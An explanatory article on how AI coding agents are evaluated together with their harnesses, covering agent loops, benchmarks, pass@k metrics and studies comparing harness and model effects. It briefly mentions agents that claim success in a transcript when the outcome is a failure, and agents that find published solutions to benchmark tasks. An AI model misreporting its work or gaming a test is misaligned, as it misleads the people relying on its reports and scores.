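# Evaluating AI agents together with the software around the model

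## What is tested when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. A language model takes in text and generates text, but by itself it cannot open a file, run a program or keep a record of what it did. The software around it, which engineers call the harness or sometimes the scaffold, supplies those abilities. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the harness's usual parts: tools, a protected space for running code, memory, limits on what the agent may do, and a loop that keeps the work going.

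A test of an agent is therefore a test of the model and its harness, the software around it, working together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines it this way. Much of the evidence about such combinations comes from programming, where success is comparatively easy to check because code either passes its tests or fails.

### One bug, from report to verdict

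SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its kernS function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the report as an example of a sound test problem. In agent testing, a problem with fixed inputs and a fixed criterion of success is called a task. The inputs here are the text of the report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair. The agent has to change the code so that kernS no longer crashes on that expression.

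The harness first assembles the prompt, the text the model receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt opens with general instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools. A tool is an operation that the model can request and the harness carries out. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The system prompt and tool definitions form the preamble, which the harness sends again with every call to the model. Next is a description of the sandbox, which covers the folders where the agent may write, its network access and when it must ask the user for permission. Codex then adds any standing instructions from the user, the current working folder and finally the user's request, here the bug report.

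The model can respond with a final message to the user or request a tool call. For the SymPy bug, a sensible first request would be to search for where the code defines kernS. The harness runs the search, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model can now ask to read the function, reproduce the crash, edit a line or run the existing tests, and the harness appends each result in the same way. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows such a sequence in Alibaba's harness, Qwen Code, in which the model runs a failing test, reads the relevant files, edits them and tests again until everything passes.

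*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, gives the agent loop in about a dozen lines of pseudocode. The loop sends the messages to the model, picks the command out of its reply, and stops if the command is "exit". Otherwise, it runs the command, adds the output to the messages and starts again.

Larger harnesses are complicated mostly because this loop can run for a long time. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that it can handle in one call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The harness uses context management to keep the history inside that window. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. Details left out of the shorter list are no longer in the prompt, so the agent must look them up again if it needs them.

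Length also costs money. Since each call repeats the whole history, the total text that Codex sends grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Caching keeps the computing bill closer to proportional to the number of steps, because the provider reuses its earlier work on any unchanged text at the start of the prompt. Bolin mentions a bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, so the starts of the prompts no longer matched and the savings were lost. A harness can therefore make the same work more expensive without changing the information the model has about the problem.

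A harness also needs runtime control, the rules that act while the agent is working: limits on time and steps, permissions, retries, detection of stuck loops, and stopping conditions. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes these rules in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness from the researchers who wrote the tutorial above. If the model formats a reply badly or a command takes too long, the harness adds an error message to the conversation and the loop continues. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the trial reaches its limit on steps or cost. The tutorial's example of a slow command is the text editor vim, which waits indefinitely for keystrokes. With a time limit, the model receives an error and can try something else instead of hanging.

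Once the model has edited SymPy and submitted its repair, a separate program, the evaluation harness, calls a grader, which may be code, another model or a person. The harness also set up the task, started the agent and recorded every step. For the SymPy bug, the grader is code that runs two groups of tests the agent never saw. The tests in the first group failed before the original repair and passed after it; here they check that kernS applied to (2*x)/(x-1) returns the right expression. The tests in the second group passed both before and after the original repair, and they catch repairs that break something else. The agent succeeds only if both groups pass.

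A trial is one such attempt, and a run is one trial of every task in a set. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, and the outcome is the state in which the agent left its environment. An agent can claim success in the transcript even when the outcome is a failure. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A coding agent can likewise report a fix that does not work.

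A test of the model alone has far fewer components than an agent test. In HumanEval, an early set of 164 handwritten programming problems, the model receives one prompt and returns a short piece of code, which a grader checks. The score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the grader. In an agent test, the model's early choices also affect what it sees later, so a mistaken edit in the fifth step can spoil the next forty. The harness influences each of those steps too.

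### Three benchmarks

A benchmark is a public set of tasks with a common method of grading. The kernS bug belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and 68.3% of the screened tasks were ruled out. The developers judged that fewer than one in ten of the final 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

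*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has longer tasks, with reference solutions that change 107 lines across four files on average. The team collected 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories for the data company Scale AI. Anyone can download 731 of them, another 858 are kept private to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of startups.

Terminal-Bench covers work that a person could do by typing commands into a terminal, from building the Linux kernel to training a small model. Each task has its own container (an isolated software environment), a human-verified solution, and tests. The maintainers revise the benchmark continually. Version 1.0 came out in May 2025 with 80 tasks, and version 4.0 came out in August 2026 with 66.

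### What else the score depends on

The instructions for running Terminal-Bench include a single command that sets the main conditions of a score: version 4.1.0 of the task set, the cloud service Modal to provide the machines, the harness Claude Code, the model Claude Sonnet 5, and five trials per task. Changing any of these may change the score. The command doesn't specify some other conditions, such as the version of the harness.

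That omission matters because harnesses change fast. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source harnesses and found between 1.5 and 18 a week, some of which install automatically. They want researchers to report the harness version along with the model. SWE-bench's maintainers do so on their leaderboard, and warn that results from versions 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. The 1.x versions extract commands from the model's ordinary text and set the randomness of its output to zero where the model allows it. The 2.x versions use the model's built-in format for tool calls and leave the randomness setting unchanged.

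Another condition is reasoning effort, a setting on many models that governs how much they work through a problem before they act. A higher setting usually uses more tokens and costs more. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from a data company that supports the benchmark, lists each entry's effort setting alongside its model and harness. Most of the leading entries ran at the maximum setting, which few people would choose for everyday work.

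Budgets vary even more. Deng and colleagues stopped every model after 50 turns. Ben Sghaier and colleagues allowed ten minutes per task, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours, which its maintainers chose so that the strongest models would almost never reach the limit. An agent that needs twenty minutes to find a correct repair would fail under the ten-minute limit and pass under the eight-hour one, even though its ability is the same. Limits on output can have the same effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes used up its output tokens, and those trials ended in error.

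The machine running the tasks also affects the result. Too little memory or processing power can stop a sound solution from finishing, and some tasks do not run on every system. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, reports results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 did not work reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI expects the effect on scores to be negligible, which is plausible for 16 tasks, but scores based on different sets of tasks are still not results from quite the same test.

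An agent with internet access can read documentation and install what it needs, as a programmer would, but it may also find a solution to the task it is being tested on. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allowed internet access and instructed agents not to look for solutions to the specific tasks. Its maintainers found this instruction surprisingly effective, but they removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

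The tasks also change, and Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users know what to do with old results. A change in the first number means the agents' working conditions have changed, so everyone must rerun the trials. A change in the second number means only the grading has changed, so the evaluation harness can regrade the stored work. If only the third number changes, old scores remain valid.

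### One trial or several

Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may repair kernS on one attempt and fail on the next. Three measures deal with this. The chance that a single trial succeeds is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k trials succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. For a task on which each trial succeeds independently with probability p:

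pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 0.75 chance of success on each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. The chance that the same agent succeeds all three times (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 0.42. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time. However, pass@k is suitable only if someone can tell which of the k attempts succeeded. A programmer with good tests can pick the working repair out of three, but a customer who has asked for a refund gets only one attempt.

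These formulas apply to one task at a time, but a benchmark averages over tasks of very unequal difficulty. An agent that always solves three tasks out of four and never solves the fourth has a pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 of 0.75, because repeating a task never changes its result. An agent that has a 75% chance of solving each task has the same pass@1, but its pass@3 is 0.98 and its pass^3 is 0.42, as calculated above. Telling these agents apart takes several trials per task. Repeated trials also give a steadier estimate of pass@1 than a single trial, which is what the average over Terminal-Bench's five trials provides.

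### Three uses of a score

People ask different things of an agent score, and the right choice of harness depends on which.

A researcher who wants to compare models should run them all in one harness, so that any difference between the scores comes from the models or from chance. SWE-bench does this in its default view of the Verified results, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. Deng and colleagues also gave all their models the same harness, SWE-agent, and the same prompt. A shared harness is still not neutral, because developers reportedly train some models for a particular harness, and a model may perform worse in another. The comparison therefore ranks the models as they perform in that harness. The choice of harness also affects how high the scores are overall. Deng and colleagues tried a second harness, Agentless, but set it aside because it had trouble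 with repairs that span several files, which make up most of their benchmark.

A company that buys a coding agent gets a model and a harness together, so it should look at the score of that pair, at settings it would be willing to pay for. The Terminal-Bench leaderboards list results by pair. On Snorkel AI's copy for version 4.0, which runs to the end of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code leads with 64.8%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both in Codex, tie at 58.2%. The table doesn't show how much of the gap of 6.6 percentage points ("points" from here on) comes from the models. Cost may matter more to a buyer, since the full evaluation cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol, for the same score.

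The remaining use is to estimate the most that a model can do, as a safety assessment requires. A score in any harness is a lower bound on what the model can do with suitable help, so the best available harness gives the most informative estimate. OpenAI's post reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, in an early harness that relied on text retrieval and 28.3% in a later one called CodeR. An assessor who had tried only the early harness would have reported less than a tenth of the later score. A better harness could raise the score further without any change to the model. OpenAI concluded that it had to repeat its risk evaluations before, during and after training, and to allow for improvements that outsiders might make.

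The same score can therefore be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. Testing every model in the same minimal harness allows a clean comparison between models but gives a poor estimate of how dangerous they are. If each developer instead uses its best harness, the tests give better estimates of what the models can do, but the comparison also reflects how much work each developer put into its harness.

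Researchers and engineers disagree about what deserves the most attention. Some think the harness drives results, so improving prompts, tools, context management and runtime control helps about as much as using a better model. Others think capable models need only a simple harness, and that elaborate ones add cost or make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. People who build and audit benchmarks often argue that checking the tests must come first, because a score means little until the tasks have been shown to require the ability being tested and the graders to identify success correctly. A fourth group considers real use the decisive test, because an agent that does well on prepared tasks may still be of little help to its intended users.

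## The view that the harness drives results

Proponents argue that a score reflects both the model and the harness, and that the harness often contributes as much as the model. The idea developed in 2024, when researchers typically gave a coding model an ordinary Linux command line, or shell.

### An interface built for the model

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that the shell suits people better than it suits models. A programmer can easily skim past the irrelevant lines of a search result, but a model has to process every line, and irrelevant text can make its later decisions worse. The shell also has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when an edit breaks the code. The team therefore treated language models as a new kind of computer user and designed a set of commands for them, which the team called an agent-computer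 interface.

They followed four rules. Commands should be simple, with few options and short documentation. Each command should do a useful amount of work, so that the model doesn't have to chain several together. Feedback should be informative but brief. Guardrails should catch common mistakes before they spread.

SWE-agent, the harness they built on these rules, shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the harness shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. The editing command replaces a range of lines and then displays the new version. When a syntax checker finds that an edit has introduced an error, the harness discards the edit, shows the model what went wrong and prompts it to try again. Only the last five tool results stay in the prompt in full, and older ones shrink to a single line each.

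With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 54 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (18.0%), while the same model with a plain shell solved 11.0%. The introduction to the SWE-agent paper reports a larger gain of 10.7 points because it uses a shell agent whose prompt had no worked example, which solved 7.3%. SWE-agent's prompt did include an example, so 7 points is the fairer estimate.

The team's test of a search tool modelled on those in code editors fits the argument about human tools especially well. The tool showed matches one at a time, and the model tended to step through every one. As a result, the agent scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool. SWE-agent also solved 13.0% of the tasks with Claude 3 Opus, but the team did not test that model with the plain shell, so they measured the benefit of the interface for only one model.

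### The case for disclosure

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should disclose the harness used to produce each score. They argue that when models of similar ability are compared on long tasks, which take many steps of tool use and error recovery, the choice of harness often changes scores as much as the choice of model, or more. If so, scores published without their harness can't be used to rank models.

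The paper's reasoning comes from control engineering. The model chooses each action, but it receives only the part of the situation that the harness puts in the prompt, and it retains nothing between calls except what the harness sends back. The harness therefore affects whether the work keeps moving towards the goal, how fast relevant information drops out of the prompt, and how many steps pass before information about an error reaches the model. The argument is convincing about the model's access to information, since a model can't respond to an error message it never receives. But the paper also treats recovery from errors as a property of the harness alone, which is too strong, because two models can receive the same message and one may fix the problem while the other repeats the error.

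The claim can be put in a form that an experiment could refute. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H:

HV(M) = the variance of B(M, H) across harnesses, with the model fixed

MV(H) = the variance of B(M, H) across models, with the harness fixed

Zhang and colleagues expect the average HV to be comparable to or larger than the average MV. They would consider this refuted if a test of comparable models on long tasks found a larger average MV.

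They ran a small test of this kind on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness keeps the whole history and does not retry failed tools. The improved one shortens the history, offers fewer tools and retries after some failures. The full one adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs, in percent:

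| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The average HV was 7.8 times the average MV.

Much of that ratio comes from what the team chose to compare. They picked three models that a public leaderboard placed close together, and they designed three harnesses to differ a lot. A wider range of models or a narrower range of harnesses could have reversed the result, and the team does not claim that the ratio holds generally. There were nine ways to compare two models across two harnesses, and the leading model changed in six of them, but three of those changes depend on a lead of half a point, which is one trial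 in 200. All three models scored higher with the full harness than with the minimal one, which is better evidence than the changes in ranking.

The paper asks for a "Harness Card" with every benchmark submission. These are the minimum contents:

| Part of the card | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, sandboxing, file and network access, time limits per task and per step, maximum steps, how the evaluation starts |
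| Tools | The list of tools, the style of their definitions, how the harness selects them, error format, which errors allow a retry, whether the model can see each tool |
| Context | Maximum length, ordering, summarising or compression, retrieval, lasting memory, caching |
| Scheduling | The agent loop and the rules for stopping, retrying, escalating, delegating and rolling back |
| Observability | Logged files, transcript format, checkpoints, traces, validation logs, whether others can audit failures afterwards |
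| Verification | How the harness reads the model's output, format checks, self-checks, test execution, detection of anomalies, checks on the final patch |
| Governance | Permissions, lists of allowed and forbidden actions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, points where a person must approve |

A card with about forty entries would show readers that two harnesses differ, but not which difference changed the score. Besides disclosure, Zhang and colleagues therefore want anyone comparing models to either run all of them in one specified harness or vary both the models and the harnesses and report the effect of each. The smallest version of the second design uses two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks and limits throughout.

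Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask for less. They want leaderboards to require submissions to state the model, the harness and dataset versions, and an identifier for the exact test environment. Each submission should also include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. All six authors work for Tessl, a London company that has built its own system for coordinating coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to stress the software around the model.

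Gorinova and colleagues' main evidence is nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on a Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer, to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. The 21.8-point gap is large, but it may not all come from the harness. Different organisations produced the entries, and the table does not list the reasoning effort, which Gorinova and colleagues say can change results.

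### Several harnesses on the same tasks

Experiments in which one team runs many harnesses under the same conditions are better evidence than leaderboards. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave every harness the same tasks, starting files, time limits and graders, but let each keep its own prompts, tools and recovery rules. The tasks cover office work as well as programming. In one, the agent reads a sales table and a company policy, leaves out returned goods, totals revenue by region, and writes a data file and a Word memo with matching figures.

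The study, from May 2026, combined six harnesses with eight models on 106 tasks. Averaged over the models, a harness called NanoBot scored 76.2 and another called OpenClaw scored 52.4, a spread of 23.8 points. Each score multiplies task completion by another language model's rating of how well the agent worked, and falls to zero if the agent breaks a security rule. On completion alone, the spread was 21.6 points.

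Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, so a user of a strong model may gain less than the 23.8 points by changing harness. The harnesses differed most on data analysis, tool use and programming, and least on office communication.

A harness that checks output and reports errors clearly could prevent some of the failures. In 36.4% of failed trials, the output broke the required format, such as by having a malformed data file or a missing row. In 24.6% of failed trials, the agent did not recover from a tool error or blocked command. In many of these trials, the model's reasoning looked plausible, but the agent did not turn it into a result that the grader could accept.

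Zheng, Han and colleagues made a similar comparison for programming in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (June 2026). They collected 350 real bug reports and feature requests in eight programming languages, and gave every harness the same instructions, one hour per task and the same grader. Qwen 3.6-flash scored between 38.6% and 66.0% across five harnesses, a spread of 27.4 points. For GLM 5.1, a stronger model, the spread was 12.5 points. OpenClaw came first with both models, but the team ran each combination of model and harness only once.

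The choice of model mattered about as much as the harness. When the team ran nine models in OpenClaw, scores ranged from 48.6% to 78.0%, a spread of 29.4 points. The harness no longer dominates with this range of models, which is much wider than the one Zhang and colleagues used.

The harness also had a large effect on cost. Running all 350 tasks with GLM 5.1 cost $86 in the cheapest harness and $769 in NanoBot, which had the lowest score of the five. OpenClaw had the highest score and cost $277.

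OpenClaw led the June programming comparison a month after finishing last in Harness-Bench, while NanoBot fell from first to near the bottom. The two studies used different tasks, different scoring and mostly different models, so the reversal has several possible causes. The reversal still counts against the idea that one harness is simply better than another.

The ranking of models can also depend on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (October 2026) compared pairings of models and harnesses on three benchmarks, including 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. It reports that on those tasks Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. A company that tested both models only in OpenHands could pick the worse one for the harness it uses. This is the best argument for attaching a score to the model and harness together, although small reversals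 may be chance when a study runs each combination only once.

### How well the harness fits the test

Evaluators also have to connect each harness to the benchmark, and a problem with the connection can be mistaken for a problem with the harness. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect directly. The SWE-bench grader accepts only a patch, which is a list of the exact changes to the code. OpenClaw is a general assistant that may finish with a prose explanation and can leave its own files among the code. It therefore needs an adapter, software that passes the task to the harness and turns the result into a patch.

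The team ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw with two adapters. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write the patch itself in its final message. One wrong line number or missing line break can make such a patch unusable, and the grader could not apply 69.1% of them. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the adapter generated the patch by comparing them with the originals. The share of unusable patches fell below 1.5%, and the score rose from 19.1% to 73.4%.

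That gain is about twice the largest spread between harnesses in the same study, although the model and harness stayed the same. The full adapter also prepared the workspace and gave fuller instructions, so the patch format may not explain all of the gain. Someone who saw only the 19.1% figure could easily have concluded that OpenClaw was a bad harness for programming.

Part of any spread between harnesses may reflect how well the testers connected each one, which weakens the case for large harness effects. Zheng and colleagues reduce the problem by extracting patches in the same way for every harness. Each harness still needs its own adapter, the code that starts it and gives it the task, and a fault in the adapter would lower the harness's score without affecting its ordinary users. Adapters are also software around the model, as a defender of the view could point out, but their effects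 give a buyer no reason to prefer one harness to another.

It helps to count how often an agent finishes normally and delivers output the grader can read, correct or not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Fail*, a study of 52,168 trials built around four harnesses, four main models and six benchmarks. The harness that solved the most tasks with a given model was not always the one that finished most reliably. Harness rankings on both measures changed with the model and the benchmark, even though the team used a common adapter and matched permissions and limits.

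### One harness with two configurations

Another way to avoid the adapter problem is to change the settings of a single harness. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) does this with Yuj, a harness Lewis built. In the control configuration, the model receives the full conversation in order at every step, and the trial ends when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. The treatment configuration keeps the same complete record but changes what the model sees and sometimes intervenes.

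The first part of the treatment shortens old tool results once the estimated prompt reaches half the context window. The newest four results stay whole. The harness removes the middle of older ones and leaves a marker in its place. A result's permitted length halves each time the number of newer results doubles. The task and the model's own messages stay unchanged, and the shortening needs no extra model call. In one trial on a bug in Django, a Python web framework, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512.

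The second part uses fixed rules to detect stalled work, such as the same command failing in the same way or repeated reading without any edit. The harness then prompts the model to stop repeating itself and try something else. In the Django trial, this happened after the model repeated an earlier request without changing any code. The third part handles a few predictable problems with commands by rewriting test commands into the expected form, blocking forbidden commands and limiting very long output from setup commands.

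Lewis tested both configurations on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 480 seconds per task. The main comparison used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with openly available weights, and a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The treatment raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. It solved 34 tasks that the control did not, and the control solved 5 that the treatment did not, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Lewis then applied the same settings to three other models without retuning them:

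| Model | Context window (tokens) | Solved with control, of 169 | Solved with treatment, of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| Devstral | 20,480 | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 20,480 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8 | 20,480 | 32 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

All four models improved in the small window, although Nemotron's gain is small enough that it could be chance. Each configuration had only one trial per task. Complete solutions also rose on SWE-Bench Pro, from 31 to 72 of 316 tasks in a window of 49,152 tokens. On FeatureBench, a harder set of feature-adding tasks, complete solutions rose only from 2 to 3 of 183, but the average share of target tests that the agent repaired rose from 10.5% to 19.6%.

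Lewis did not test the three parts of the treatment separately. Shortening probably mattered most in the main comparison, since it took effect in 140 of the 169 trials, while the detector found a stall in only 31. The control is also a weak baseline because it stops when the window is full, whereas a harness such as Codex compacts the history and continues. The treated agent took about twice as many steps in total, partly because the control stopped early. The experiment shows that managing a full window is better than stopping, but not that this method is better than the summaries other harnesses use.

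The benefit also depends on the context window being small. At 262,144 tokens, the two configurations solved almost the same number of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, the larger window alone raised the number of tasks the control solved from 43 to 102, so the treatment had recovered about half of the solutions lost to the small window. That could matter a great deal to someone running a model on a machine with little memory, but a user whose model already has a large enough window would see little or no gain in completed tasks.

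## The view that capable models need only a simple harness

Lewis's treatment stopped helping once the model had a large context window, and Yao and colleagues found that the performance of stronger models varied less between harnesses. Both results fit the view that a capable model solves about as many tasks in a minimal harness as in an elaborate one, and that the added complexity mainly changes the cost.

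### A harness with one tool

The usual example of a minimal harness is mini-SWE-agent. The same team had earlier built SWE-agent, which has special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. They left these commands out of mini-SWE-agent. The model's only tool is the shell, and it uses ordinary Linux commands to read a file, change a line or run the tests. The core loop is about 100 lines long, according to *Notes on mini-swe-agent*.

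The argument for a simple harness is that a shell can already do what specialized tools do. An editing command that rejects broken code is of little help to a model that seldom breaks code, yet the harness still sends the command's description with every call to the model. The command is more useful for a model that often breaks code.

mini-SWE-agent has no context management either, so a trial ends when the history outgrows the context window. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, saw this happen in 11 of 45 trials when they ran Qwen3.8-27B on the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode compact the history, and each lost at most one trial this way. However, the model failed most of the same tasks in those harnesses too, so compaction would probably have rescued few of the 11.

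### How many tasks each harness solves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses its own general-purpose harnesses to estimate a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sceptics expected models to do better in Claude Code and Codex, because the developers of those harnesses had tuned them for their own models. So in February 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a more complex harness that calls the model before each step for advice, several possible actions and ratings of those actions.

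METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The test may have been slightly unfair to the developers' harnesses, which usually have a person checking in. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Both models are now several releases old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

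Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, made a similar comparison with newer models and 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and both also ran in deepagents, a neutral harness that supports models from different companies. Each combination had two trials per task. Opus's success rate was 1.25 percentage points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. The interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. GPT-5.5's success rate was 1.25 points higher in Codex than in the neutral harness, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. Neither developer's harness had a clear advantage, but the intervals are wide enough that either could have an advantage of several points.

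The Opus average combines two opposite results. On 61 tasks from company code, Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points (interval −17.2 to −0.8). On 19 problems from programming contests, it led by 23.7 points (interval +2.6 to +44.7). Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. If it is real, a company that treats the two harnesses as interchangeable could get much worse results. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses, and its scores on company code differed by only 1.6 points.

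The comparison also depends on how timeouts are scored. Opus reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 trials in the neutral harness and in only one trial in Anthropic's. The grader scored whatever code existed when time ran out, and 11 of those 32 trials passed. A design document written before the study called for counting timeouts as failures. Under that rule, Anthropic's harness would have led by between 5 and 6 points instead of trailing by 1.25.

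*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark of terminal work. The tasks include debugging, computer security and model training. Each model attempted each task once per harness, with a 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
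|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, the harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap was with MiniMax, where Goose differed from the other two harnesses by 8 points, and the interval for its difference from OpenCode was 0 to 18 points. With 50 tasks, each worth 2 points, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Vats and Golev also describe Goose as a heavyweight harness, so their results support the claim that harnesses solve similar numbers of tasks, but not that a minimal one is enough.

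OpenCode's token figure, which like Goose's includes tokens spent on failed trials, is about 40 times as high as Goose's. That ratio is probably too high, because Goose's totals average roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which seems implausibly low for a harness that resends its instructions and a growing history each time. Its counter may leave out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, although they list differences in token accounting as one likely cause of the gap. The totals for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which they collected in the same way, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

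*HarnessTax* (2026), a study by Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and Arena, a company that ranks AI models, compared Claude Code and Codex with Pi, a minimal open-source harness with four basic tools. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* that the study tested seven models in each harness. It used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and repeated each task three times. Switching harnesses changed success rates by a few points and costs by up to five times. Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Harness Margin Opportunity* that none of the 42 comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference in quality, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code.

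The repeated trials make this better evidence than single runs, but 30 tasks per benchmark is still a small sample. Some of the tasks were also too easy to show differences between the harnesses. Fuentes Leone (2026) notes in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* that Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% in all three harnesses, which left almost no room for a better harness to raise the score.

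*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much harder tasks, taken from professional work in fields from agriculture to law. Experts contributed projects they had already completed, and an agent gets up to five hours for each task. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of the 152 public tasks, depending on which of five harnesses it ran in, a spread of 4.9 points. Fourteen models run in one harness, OpenClaw, passed between 4.3% and 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. The second spread is larger partly because some of the models are weak, but a buyer choosing from that list would gain more from picking the right model than from picking the right harness for GPT-5.5.

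The team also built ALE-Claw, a simplified version of OpenClaw without features such as long-term memory and user preferences. Removing these features did not appear to lower the pass rate. With GPT-5.5, ALE-Claw passed 23.0% of tasks and OpenClaw passed 21.1%. With Claude Opus 4.7, ALE-Claw passed 18.4% and OpenClaw passed 15.1%.

Other rows of the same results fit the view less well. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw but only 7.2% in Codex, its own developer's harness. This 13.3-point gap is almost as large as the spread between the fourteen models, and with 152 tasks it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.9-point spread for GPT-5.5 may therefore not apply to other models.

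### Why a light harness can cost more

A short preamble saves tokens on every call, but the number of calls can matter more. Let P be the number of tokens in the preamble, h the number of tokens each step adds to the history, and n the number of steps. The first call sends P tokens, the second sends P + h, and the last sends P + (n − 1)h. Together they come to:

total input = nP + h·n(n − 1)/2

The preamble adds the same number of tokens to every step's input, while the history keeps growing, so on long jobs the history makes up most of the input. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the harness never compacts it. An elaborate harness with a 16,600-token preamble that finishes in 100 steps sends 1.66 million tokens of preamble and 4.95 million of history, or 6.6 million in total. A minimal harness with an 800-token preamble that takes 140 steps sends 0.11 million tokens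 of preamble and 9.73 million of history, or 9.8 million in total. In this example, the minimal harness uses less input only if it finishes in fewer than 115 steps.

However, the larger preamble, when repeated, outweighs the repeated history for the first 34 steps of a job. Someone who mostly asks for small fixes therefore pays relatively more for an elaborate harness than someone who gives it long jobs.

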